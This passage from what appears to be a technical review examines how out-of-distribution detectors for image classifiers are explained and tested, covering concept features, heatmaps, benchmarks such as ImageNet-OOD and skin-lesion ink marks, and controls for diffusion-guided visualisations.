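SAID and CAPS are new detectors, and their concepts explain their own scores. A softmax or Mahalanobis detector attached to the same classifier may weight those features quite differently, or depend on something the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Using the concepts to explain an existing detector would require a further step like Choi and colleagues' completeness test.

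### How stable are the concepts?

Karmacharya and colleagues write that in-distribution and out-of-distribution images activate distinct sets of sparse features. Other results suggest that this depends on how different the out-of-distribution images are from the known classes. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) studied photographs of plants that an ImageNet classifier mislabelled as plant pots. These photographs activated the features typical of plant pots, but more weakly and less selectively than real plant pots do, and they barely activated the features of an unrelated class. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) report that out-of-distribution images close to the known classes activate class features much as in-distribution images do.

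When a foreign image looks similar to in-distribution images, a list of its active concepts would look nearly normal, and the evidence for rejecting it would lie in exactly how strongly each concept is active. Shin and Kim measure these strengths with a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the 16 most active feature directions of the predicted class. Adding this distance to 18 existing detectors improved their AUROC on such images with all seven classifiers tested. Shin and Kim do not claim that these features are interpretable to humans, so better detection from sparse features is not evidence that they have clear meanings.

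Shin and Kim also give two reasons for caution about naming features. Earlier work found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn substantially different features. In their own autoencoder, only about one in six of an image's active features was also active in another image of the same class (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.09). A class's average code may therefore describe few of its individual members, although denser codes like SAID's could overlap more.

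### Maps of where

A region map avoids the problem of naming, since it only has to mark pixels. Hornauer and Belagiannis, in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a decoder network to draw such maps from a fixed classifier's penultimate features and predicted class. The decoder needs examples of correct maps. For an in-distribution image, the correct map is zero everywhere. For a foreign training image $x_o$, the procedure finds the in-distribution image $x_{i^*}$ that belongs to the predicted class and has the closest features, and subtracts one from the other:

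$$h_o = \text{norm}(x_{i^*}) - \text{norm}(x_o),$$

where norm rescales pixel values to between −1 and 1. At test time, the score is the average strength of the map that the decoder draws, with stronger maps meaning more out-of-distribution.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method's FPR95, averaged over six foreign sets, was 15.37%, compared with 36.52% for the best of five existing detectors. Its decoder had trained on 10,000 foreign images, an advantage most of the other detectors lacked. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 classes, the method's AUROC was 85.28%, about the same as the best existing detector's 85.53%.

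The maps are less informative than the scores. In Hornauer and Belagiannis's examples of landscapes and textures, the response covers the entire image. This follows from the training targets, because two unrelated photographs differ at almost every pixel. Two pictures of the same white dog would also differ strongly if the dog were on the left in one and on the right in the other, while pictures of a cow and a horse of the same colour and posture might differ little. The decoder's input makes precise localisation even harder, because a ResNet's penultimate features are averages over all positions in the image. The decoder therefore has to infer the layout from what it has learned about similar feature vectors.

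One test altered the lighting in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse. As the brightness rose, the map marked more of the image as out-of-distribution, until little besides the horse's head remained in-distribution. The cause was the brightness of the whole picture, which a map cannot show, so a viewer who saw only the final map might attribute the result to the horse's body or its surroundings.

### Maps turned into a number

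Chen, Li and colleagues, in *GAIA*, start from attribution maps, which use gradients to show which parts of an image support the predicted class. They noticed that these maps are often orderly for in-distribution images and scattered for foreign ones. The gradients themselves also differ. For in-distribution images, many of the gradients of the predicted class's logit $f_{\hat c}$ with respect to the network's internal feature maps are exactly zero, and for foreign images far fewer are. One version of GAIA measures the share of non-zero gradients in each channel $A$ of width $W$ and height $H$,

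$$\frac{1}{WH}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial f_{\hat c}}{\partial A_{ij}} \ne 0\Big\}\Big|,$$

and combines the channels by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The other version uses the average gradient in each channel.

With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, counting non-zero gradients gave an average FPR95 of 3.26%, compared with 26.36% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet, the averaging version did better than the counting version, with an FPR95 of 37.42%, but two existing methods had lower rates. Chen and colleagues say that GAIA performs worse on vision transformers, to which attribution methods are less well suited.

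GAIA uses explanations to detect out-of-distribution images, but it does not explain its detections. It counts the non-zero gradients and discards their positions, so the final score does not show which image region or property produced it. The maps it starts from explain the predicted class, not the detector's decision.

One could instead compute an attribution map from the detector's own score. For the clear cat picture in the earlier example, the energy score's gradient comes almost entirely from the cat logit, so this map would look almost the same as a map for the cat logit alone. The map might outline the cat perfectly without showing whether the detector responded to the cat's shape, fur or colour.

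Choi and colleagues' concept scores can supply both kinds of information, because the method computes them at every grid position before taking the maximum. For the dolphin picture, one could plot the "wavy surface" score over the grid and check whether it is high only on the water or also on the dolphin's wet back. If it were high on both, the concept would need a different name.

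## Which features do detectors rely on in controlled tests?

A concept's name or the outline on a region map suggests which property of an image a detector responds to. Researchers can test this by changing that property, keeping everything else as constant as possible, and measuring the detector's score again. They have done this for an image's class, its style, and the colour of stray marks on it.

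### New classes in familiar-looking photographs

Most standard test sets change content and appearance together, so *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a set that changes almost only the content. The in-distribution data are ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and the new classes come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains those 1,000. Both were collected in the same way, so they should differ little in resolution, framing or photographic style.

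Finding classes that are really new took more work:

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower category in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that organises ImageNet. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for example, because it includes ice cream, a known class.
2. They removed all living things, whose categories overlap in ways that WordNet does not record. "Herbivore" includes photographs of cattle, but WordNet does not list cattle as a kind of herbivore.
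3. They removed classes that a classifier could treat as a variety of a known one. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is not clearly foreign to such a network.
4. They inspected the remaining classes by hand and dropped look-alikes. Nearly every picture of an "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is a known class.

The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes. Because of the second step, it contains no new animals or plants, so it can't show how detectors handle an unfamiliar species.

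Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent for seven of the detectors. OpenImage-O is an earlier set of new classes from a different photo collection. In the last two columns, the in-distribution images are sketches or artistic renditions of known classes, and the out-of-distribution images are the ImageNet-OOD photographs.

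| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches | ImageNet-OOD against renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 | 37.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 | 36.9 |
| Max-Cosine (largest cosine similarity to a class) | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 | 36.3 |
| ViM (combines features and logits) | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
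| ASH-B (discards small activations) | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 | 46.2 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats the softmax baseline by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD it is slightly worse than the baseline, and the best of the nine detectors, Max-Cosine, gains only 0.9 points. Much of the apparent progress since the baseline therefore disappears when images of the new classes look like ImageNet photographs. This is likely because the two collections differ in style, although OpenImage-O's classes could also be less similar to the known ones.

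Every figure in the last two columns is below 50%. With the nearest-neighbour score, a photograph of a new class ranks above a sketch of a known class about three times in four. A threshold low enough to accept most of the sketches would accept an even larger share of the new-class photographs.

This comparison alone doesn't show that detectors are more sensitive to style, because a sketch may be a bigger change than a new class. To compare changes of similar size, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured each image's distance to its closest ImageNet-1K image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They sorted the renditions and the new-class photographs into 100 groups each by this distance. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct (which limits unusually large activations) detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. This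 result depends on how much style and content each affect the measured distance. If style affects the distance less than it affects the classifier's features, a rendition can still be a bigger change for the classifier than a new-class photograph at the same distance.

In one example, an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich scored higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images on the softmax baseline and on three newer detectors, energy, ViM and ReAct. After a zoom, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and the photograph's softmax score still exceeded those of 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Its energy score exceeded only 83.7% of theirs, its ViM score 61.6% and its ReAct score 61.4%. The zoom changed both the size of the bird and how much of its surroundings was visible, so the example doesn't show which change the detectors responded to.

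Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also ran seven detectors on five networks with random weights. They argue that an untrained network has no in-distribution data, so every AUROC should be about 50%. AUROC was about 50% for the new classes, but the detectors consistently rated blurred photographs as out-of-distribution, and noisy photographs and renditions as in-distribution. The argument is weaker for detectors that also store features of the training images, such as the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, because even random features can change with blur. Either way, part of the response to appearance comes from the network's architecture and the score's formula and doesn't depend on learned weights.

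### The same images with different labels

An earlier benchmark exposed the same weakness, mainly by changing which images count as foreign. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) noticed that around 15% of the test images in Tiny ImageNet, a common foreign set for CIFAR-10, show CIFAR-10 classes. For instance, Tiny ImageNet has six breeds of dog, and rejecting any of them was counted as correct. The researchers moved such images to the in-distribution side and retested existing detectors.

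| Detector | FPR95, old labels | FPR95, new labels | AUROC, old labels | AUROC, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46 | 55.0 | 99.8 | 88.8 |
| Energy | 1.56 | 50.6 | 99.5 | 90.4 |
| MCD (two classifiers trained to disagree on foreign images) | 0.01 | 68.6 | 99.9 | 88.9 |

Suppose a detector recognises only which dataset an image comes from, and nothing about its content. Each dataset has 10,000 test images, and 1,500 from Tiny ImageNet are moved to the in-distribution side. To accept 95% of the 11,500 in-distribution images, the detector accepts all of CIFAR-10 and 925 of the 1,500 moved images, or 62%. It can't distinguish the moved images from the rest of Tiny ImageNet, so it also accepts 62% of the Tiny ImageNet images that remain out-of-distribution. The reported rates of 51% to 69% lie on either side of this figure.

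The same calculation gives an AUROC of 93.5%, somewhat higher than the three detectors reached. Relabelling alone would produce their lower figures only if Tiny ImageNet's dogs and cats scored well below its other images, so something else in the test probably changed too. Still, the near-perfect results under the old labels are compatible with detectors that can tell datasets apart but are poor at recognising dogs.

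### Grading content and style separately

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that content is the main influence on most detectors, which seems to contradict these results. They object to dividing images into foreign and known because the boundary is often arbitrary. For example, some benchmarks count "African bush elephant" as a new class although "African elephant" is a known one. They instead graded each image by its distance from ImageNet-1K in content and, separately, in appearance.

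The grading uses CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into one feature space. Long and colleagues wrote short texts that combine an object with a style, and used them to train a rotation of the feature space. After the rotation, changing the object in a text should mainly affect the first half of its feature vector, and changing the style should mainly affect the second half. They then applied the rotation to images. An image's content shift is the distance from the first half of its vector to that of the closest ImageNet-1K image, and its appearance shift is measured the same way using the second half. They divided each shift into eight levels, which gave 64 groups of ImageNet-21K photographs.

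ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles, so the tests also used images generated by a text-to-image diffusion model, with style prompts ranging from "HDR photo" to "papercut". The table shows how many AUROC points a detector gained or lost, on average, with each additional level of shift. The classifier was a ResNet-50.

| Score | Photographs, content | Photographs, appearance | Generated images, content | Generated images, appearance |
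|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm (size of the gradients) | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

On photographs, most detectors gained nearly 40 points between the lowest and highest levels of content shift. Greater differences in appearance made foreign images slightly harder to detect, perhaps because the classifier had more trouble recognising the content. On the generated images, which had stronger styles, greater differences in appearance made foreign images easier to detect for three of the four scores. The Mahalanobis score gained slightly more from one level of appearance shift than from one level of content shift.

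Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm relies less on content than other detectors do. This was true for the photographs, but on the generated images GradNorm responded to content more than any other score in the table. Its behaviour seems to depend on the kind of image, so a visualisation made from generated images might not show how GradNorm treats photographs.

The two benchmarks' results conflict less than they seem to. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky chose ImageNet-21K photographs because they resemble ImageNet-1K in style, so their benchmark had little variation in appearance. A one-level change in content is also not equivalent to a one-level change in appearance. Long and colleagues measured which foreign images are easiest to detect, while the comparison with sketches measured whether detectors accept known classes in a new style, so a detector can improve as content becomes more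 foreign and still reject a sketch of a dog.

### Ink on skin lesions

A change in appearance can also affect only a small part of the image. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied unfamiliar marks, such as a doctor's ink or a colour chart placed beside a skin lesion. They found that detectors usually do better when the mark resembles the part of the image that the classifier examines, although one would expect a mark to be easier to detect the less it resembles the training data. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit.

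They annotated marks by colour in 11,355 images from public datasets. For the main tests, they trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign lesions, using only images without ink, rulers or charts. They compared the average colour of each kind of mark with that of a lesion, a reddish brown. Red, orange and yellow marks counted as similar, and green, blue, black and grey marks and purple ink counted as dissimilar.

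Anthony and colleagues' headline result is that the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, but they do not say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Their supplement gives AUROCs of 77.0% for red ink and 63.6% for the other colours combined. Black ink's AUROC would be about 45.5%, which is worse than chance, if the difference is in percentage points, and about 58.5% if it is relative. The relative reading is more likely, because they chose the best-performing network layer for each kind of mark, and the best of many layers should rarely do worse than chance.

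The table gives AUROCs in per cent for four of the five common scores, all on the same ResNet-18 classifiers. The fifth, the energy score, was not tested. For the last two columns, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts but kept their texture. They turned the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the colour of a lesion.

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts | Similar charts turned black | Dissimilar charts turned lesion-coloured |
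|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 61.7 |
| ODIN | 72.8 | 72.4 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 62.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 93.8 | 96.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.7 | 70.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 85.9 | 89.0 |

Recolouring a chart within the same photograph tests the effect of colour while keeping the clinic and camera fixed. Without this control, detectors might be responding to differences in clinic or camera between images with red charts and images with blue ones. Turning charts black lowered the AUROC of all four scores. Giving them the colour of a lesion raised the AUROC of three scores but lowered that of the nearest-neighbour score.

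Softmax and ODIN also look less immune in the test with recoloured charts. Their AUROCs rose by more than five points when dissimilar charts were given the colour of a lesion, which was more than the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose.

Anthony and colleagues recoloured charts but not ink, where the gaps are largest. Recolouring showed that dataset bias can't fully explain the results for charts, where the effect on the Mahalanobis score is between one and three points. The 13-point gap with ink could still be due to some unknown peculiarity of the images that contain only red ink. There are just 22 of these, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. The gap for the Mahalanobis score also appeared with two other network architectures, at about 28 and 10 points, but these tests reused the same 22 images.

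### Changing what the classifier looks for

A separate experiment on chest X-rays changed the training data rather than the marks. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to diagnose an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region. They trained one group of networks on ordinary X-rays and another on copies in which they had darkened the heart. They then placed small squares of varying brightness at random positions in test images and measured how well the Mahalanobis score detected the squares.

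With ordinary training, the AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% as the squares changed from very bright to very dark. With the darkened hearts, it instead fell by 4.3% as the squares changed from dark to bright. This reversal is the best evidence that the classifier's task matters, because the squares themselves could not have caused it. The effect is modest, though, and the squares are artificial.

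The large comparison covered 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, with 3,795 settings. On the real skin images, detectors that use hidden-layer features lost an average of 7.1 AUROC points when the marks had dissimilar colours, while those based on the classifier's outputs or its last features lost 1.5. Detectors that need special training lost 6.5 points on average and those that need a separate model lost 6.8, but results varied widely. Only one detector, which scores an image by how badly a diffusion model reconstructs it, had no loss on any of the three skin benchmarks.

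A detector can have a small loss and still perform poorly. In the table, the softmax score barely distinguishes images with colour charts from ordinary ones, whatever the colour, whereas the Mahalanobis score detects nearly all of them. On dissimilar ink, however, softmax is about five points better than Mahalanobis.

The benchmarks with industrial parts add less support, as they contain only 16 and 18 foreign images. For metal nuts, the cut-off between similar and dissimilar colours also falls between distances of 40.9 and 45.1, and the supplement's tables are inconsistent about whether black or blue counts as similar.

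### How a large colour change can go unnoticed

Anthony and colleagues attribute the losses to the low weight that many feature-based detectors, including the Mahalanobis score, give to directions in which the training data vary widely. Suppose the training features have a variance of 9 along a direction that follows colour and 0.25 along one that follows fine texture. A mark that moves the features by 3 along the colour direction adds $3^2/9 = 1$ to the squared distance, while a mark that moves them by only 1 along the texture direction adds $1^2/0.25 = 4$.

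To test whether colour does lie along high-variance directions, they computed the principal components of the training features and measured how well each one separates similar from dissimilar marks. If $F_{\text{diss}}v_k$ and $F_{\text{sim}}v_k$ are the features of the two groups along component $v_k$, the measure is

$$I_k = \max\big(\text{AUC}(F_{\text{diss}}v_k, F_{\text{sim}}v_k),\; 1-\text{AUC}(F_{\text{diss}}v_k, F_{\text{sim}}v_k)\big),$$

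where AUC is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart. The measure ranges from 0.5 for a component that ignores the difference to 1 for one that separates them perfectly. In one early layer, the rank correlation between $I_k$ and the variance of the component was 0.47. Colour-sensitive components thus tend to have high variance, but many don't.

Better support comes from an intervention that removed from the features the five most colour-sensitive components, identified using the colour charts. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC for ink of dissimilar colours from 63.6% to 75.8% and hardly changed it for red ink. Removing ten components instead lowered both figures below 60%. One of the five detectors tested did worse on both kinds of ink with this method.

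The nearest-neighbour score doesn't divide by the variance, yet its gap on ink is even larger. A related explanation may be that an image can move along a direction in which training images are widely spread and still have close neighbours. The layer also matters. In some layers, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than purple or black, so a visualisation of the score at one layer could show a strong dependence on colour that is absent at another.

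### What a classifier has no reason to learn

These experiments concern properties to which a detector is too sensitive or not sensitive enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that there is a more basic problem, which is that a classifier is trained to learn features that separate its own classes, not features that separate those classes from everything else. Detectors that measure distances between features test whether an input's features are unusual, and those that use the logits test whether the classifier is unsure of the label, but neither is the same as testing whether the input came from another distribution.

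In a small test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified these three with about 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Telling a cat from a truck required features for fur or legs, but not the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. In a similar test with the logits, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

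The same paper tries to measure how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on labelled features from both ImageNet-1K and an out-of-distribution dataset. It treats this "oracle" as the upper limit for any feature-based detector. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD is more than five points below perfect. The paper calls this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a detector with a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one can't. Earlier layers may also retain information that the last features have lost, as Karmacharya and colleagues found for textures.

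Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful principal components raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But finding these components required the out-of-distribution images, and the best ones for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Anthony and colleagues used a special case of this selection when they removed the colour components. Removing them helps if the unfamiliar marks differ in colour, which researchers have to know in advance.

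A related test in the paper replaced the covariance of a ResNet-50's features step by step with the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal weight. Each step made the Gaussian model fit the training data worse but improved detection of ImageNet-OOD. These results on ordinary photographs agree with Anthony and colleagues' explanation.

Several remedies help only in part. With the softmax score, the share of ImageNet-OOD images that pass at the 95% setting fell from 77.4% for a ResNet-50 to 56.2% for the largest DINOv2. Adding an "other" class worked only for out-of-distribution images similar to the "other" images used in training. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

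A generative model may also fail to distinguish its training data from other images. A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet often accurately reconstructed noisy images from a texture collection it had never trained on. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, its loss also failed to identify the textures as out-of-distribution. The model seems to have learned to remove noise from local patterns in general, including patterns that do not belong to any ImageNet object.

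### Missing familiar features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on a classifier's logits respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. On this account, a photograph of a house number gets a low score because it has no fur, wheels or wings. The digits contribute nothing to the score because the network has no features for them.

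The hypothesis predicts that detectors can miss an unknown object when a familiar one is also in the picture. If a picture contains a clear cat beside an unknown machine, the cat can still produce logits of about (6, 1, 0) for cat, dog and truck, and both the softmax and energy detectors would accept the picture. The hypothesis also explains why a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks can mistake dogs for cats, because dogs have most of the features the network learned to detect in cats.

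The colour charts nearly test this prediction, because a chart adds something new to the image but leaves the lesion in view. The softmax score and ODIN detect charts only slightly better than chance. The Mahalanobis score detects them almost perfectly, so the hypothesis shouldn't be extended to every detector. A chart evidently changes features in earlier layers but hardly changes the classifier's outputs. Detectors that compare an image's active features with a typical pattern, like SAID, can also respond to an extra feature.

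This difference affects how to interpret a generated image. For a detector that follows the hypothesis, a high-scoring image would show the familiar features that produce its score, but not that an unknown object could be added without lowering the score. The same detector might accept a counterfactual that adds a dog to a rejected scene and leaves every unfamiliar object in place.

### Catching errors instead of new classes

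One reply to these criticisms is that users mostly want to know when the classifier is likely to be wrong, whether because the class is new, the image is blurred or the case is difficult, so a detector doesn't need to recognise foreign images specifically. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also tested detectors against this aim. In that test, a detector should accept the images that the classifier labels correctly and reject the rest, including every image of a new class.

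With ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD combined, the maximum softmax probability baseline reached an AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 83.1% for the energy score, 65.9% for the Mahalanobis score and 55.0% for the nearest-neighbour score. The baseline also came first when the known classes appeared as corrupted photographs, renditions or sketches. These results give good support for the baseline, which is the oldest and simplest score, but little reason to use the more elaborate ones.

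The results for Max-Logit, which scores an image by its largest logit, show why detectors rank differently under the two aims. Max-Logit beat the baseline by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but lost by 2.8 points at detecting errors. It ranked the new-class images almost exactly as the baseline did, and its advantage came from giving higher scores to ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. Those higher scores help a detector accept everything from ImageNet but make it worse at catching the classifier's mistakes.

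The reply also answers one of the objections in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and the classifier is often unsure about them. The logit-based scores separate them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Low scores for these photographs are mistakes if the detector is meant to identify foreign images, but reasonable if it is meant to warn that a single label may be wrong. But the reply doesn't help with dogs that a network confidently labels as trucks, because those labels are wrong too. Across 14 models and three foreign sets, the softmax detector at the 95% setting passed an average of 66.5% of foreign images, and the classifier had no correct label for any of them.

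Anthony and colleagues question whether detectors used in medicine should target classifier errors. Ink or a chart can hide the evidence needed for a diagnosis, and the classifier may still give the correct answer by luck. Under the error-based definition, a detector should accept that image, although a doctor would have no reason to trust the result. In their skin images, purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points and black ink by about 9. The Mahalanobis score tends to miss marks with dissimilar colours like these, so the images it misses include some on which the classifier makes many more mistakes.

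## How can we tell that a visualisation shows the detector and not the generator?

Recolouring a chart in a real photograph changes only one property, whereas a generated picture has many properties, any of which the generator may have supplied. A diffusion model trained on photographs draws recognisable objects whatever score guides it, so a guided picture of a horse in a field may contain the field only because the generator usually draws horses in fields. With a weak image prior, the search can instead raise the score with unrecognisable patterns, as plain ascent does.

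Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off on a classifier. They took MACO's pictures for a vision transformer and removed the transparency mask, random cropping and added noise one after another. The average logit rose from 5.12 to 11.7, while the Fréchet Inception Distance to real photographs worsened from 211 to 325. They also point out that a picture may have to depart from natural image statistics to reveal a spurious feature.

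A strong generator doesn't prevent meaningless patterns either. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested whether diffusion guidance produces valid, realistic counterfactuals for classifiers without adversarial training. The classifiers steered the generator, but the resulting images were adversarial examples that did not show the intended class. A guided picture can therefore have both faults, with objects that come from the generator and an invisible pattern that accounts for the score.

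### Separating the two contributions

The guided target density is the generator's density multiplied by $e^{\lambda S(x)}$, where $\lambda$ is the guidance strength. For any visible feature $F$, such as grass, this gives

$$\text{odds}_{\text{guided}}(F) = \text{odds}_{\text{gen}}(F)\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[e^{\lambda S}\mid F]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[e^{\lambda S}\mid \text{not }F]}.$$

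The odds on the right come from the generator alone, and the fraction is the effect of guidance. In the example of four kinds of image, the generator of street photographs draws grass in 15% of images, and guidance at $\lambda=1$ raises this to 88%, which multiplies the odds by about 42.

A factor above one still doesn't prove that the detector responds to grass. Suppose a different detector responds only to horses, with $e^{S}=9$ for any horse and 1/9 for anything else. The street generator puts grass in half of its horse images and in one in nine of its other images. Guidance by this detector would raise the share of images with grass from 15% to 46%, although grass has no effect on the detector's score.

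Researchers have several ways to control for the generator's contribution, most of them developed on classifiers. The last column of the table refers to tests of the pictures, not of detection accuracy.

| Control | Result that counts against a picture | What it would mean | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn guidance off | The feature is just as common | The generator supplies it | Classifiers, and detectors on a small scale |
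| Use random weights | The feature still appears | It does not depend on what the network learned | Classifiers |
| Swap detectors, keep generator and seed | The pictures barely change | The generator dominates, or both detectors favour the same things | Classifiers, and partly detectors |
| Use a second generator | The feature disappears | It depends on the first generator | Only partial comparisons |
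| Ask people to predict scores | The pictures do not help | They omit or obscure what determines the score | Classifiers |

*Generative Models* (2026) notes that the sampler ignores the guiding label entirely at a guidance strength of zero. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses this as a baseline for classifiers. It shows Stable Diffusion's ordinary picture of an object next to a version optimised so that an adversarially trained classifier recognises it and a standard one does not. In the optimised versions, the objects keep their shapes but acquire smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The ordinary pictures lack these surfaces, so the smoothness comes from the optimisation.

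For detectors, Gao and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared guided with unguided samples on CIFAR-10, but they plotted the samples as points on a map. A proper comparison would count features across many images, because guidance reduces variety.

If a picture shows what a network has learned, randomising the network's weights should change the picture. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies this check to a method that alters a photograph to raise a chosen response in the network. With the trained classifier, a photograph of a junco changed towards whichever bird class was the target. With some layers randomised, it changed towards seemingly random targets, and as more layers were randomised, it stopped changing at all. The method passed the check, but the photograph stopped changing simply because the term that keeps the image close to the original came to outweigh the network's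 response.

The same could happen with a detector, because an untrained network may have much weaker gradients. *Feature Accentuation* found that models differ greatly in the range of strengths over which the picture visibly changes. A fair test would adjust the guidance until each score had risen by the same number of its own standard deviations. It should also recompute any stored class means or covariances from the untrained network's features.

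The untrained detector's pictures may differ from the unguided ones, since detectors on random networks respond consistently to blur and noise. If a feature appears under guidance with both trained and random weights, but is absent when guidance is off, it probably comes from the architecture or the score's formula.

**Swapped detectors.** When two detectors $A$ and $B$ guide the same generator at the same strength, the ratio of their target densities is

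$$\frac{q_A(x)}{q_B(x)} \propto e^{\lambda(S_A(x)-S_B(x))}.$$

We can swap one detector for another, keep the generator fixed, and compare the results. The generator's density cancels in the ratio of the two target densities. Starting both runs from the same noise, with a deterministic sampler, also removes differences due to chance. The cancellation is exact only for the target densities, which real samplers approximate. Anything both detectors favour also cancels, so the comparison cannot reveal a background cue that they both favour.

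One can also search for images on which two models disagree. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) calls this controversial sampling and uses it with classifiers to make images that people find ambiguous. *DiG-IN* used the same idea to find an error that CLIP makes when it classifies images by comparing them with class names. CLIP labelled a generated image of a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon", but an ordinary ImageNet classifier did not. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein then retrieved real photographs of spoons on wooden tables and got the same result, so the error was not an artefact of the generator.

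Yoon and colleagues' search for outliers that detectors accept comes closest to a swap for detectors. It used the same generators with every detector, but those generators could produce only images of house numbers and faces.

Repeating the test with a generator trained on different photographs would show whether a feature depends on the first generator. The size of the effect can differ between generators, so we can only expect them to agree on its direction. In the four-image example, guidance by the ratio to base B multiplies the odds of grass by about 42 with the street generator but only by about 4 with the farm generator, because the farm images without grass are mostly horses indoors, which also score well. Even if two generators agree on the direction, they could do so because they were trained on similar web photographs and share a bias.

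A useful picture should help someone predict the detector's score for a new image. Fel and colleagues tested this on classifiers with 174 people. Each person saw pictures made for a class, then two copies of one photograph with different parts covered, and had to choose the copy that would activate the class more. People who saw MACO's pictures did better than those who saw pictures from the older Fourier method, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures.

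Real photographs are a harder baseline to beat. *Natural images are more informative for interpreting CNN activations* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) found that natural images gave people more information than synthetic visualisations did. No one appears to have run such a study on a detector's score. The study would have to include cases where common sense is wrong, because anyone can guess without a visualisation that a detector trained on horses scores horses highly.

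### Do synthesised images take the same path?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked inside the network instead. If a synthesised cat explains how a classifier recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, in the intermediate layers as well as at the output. They tested pictures made for the output classes of Inception-V1, using the standard Fourier method. At each layer they computed the rank correlation $r$ between the activations of two images and rescaled it:

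$$\frac{r(\text{synthesised},\text{natural, same class}) - r(\text{natural, different classes})}{r(\text{natural, same class}) - r(\text{natural, different classes})}.$$

A value of 1 means that the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of another class does. The value was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

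Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that low-level features may differ, but the mismatch extends to layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. Their conclusion is sound for the method they tested, although similar activations only indirectly show that two images share a path through the network. They describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a picture.

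This limitation matters most for diffusion guidance. An unguided diffusion picture of a cat would probably pass the check because it has the textures and parts of a real cat, even though no detector influenced it. The check can catch unnatural patterns that raise the score but not natural objects that the generator added, so it also needs controls with guidance turned off and with random weights. Someone who can modify a network can also deliberately make its feature visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

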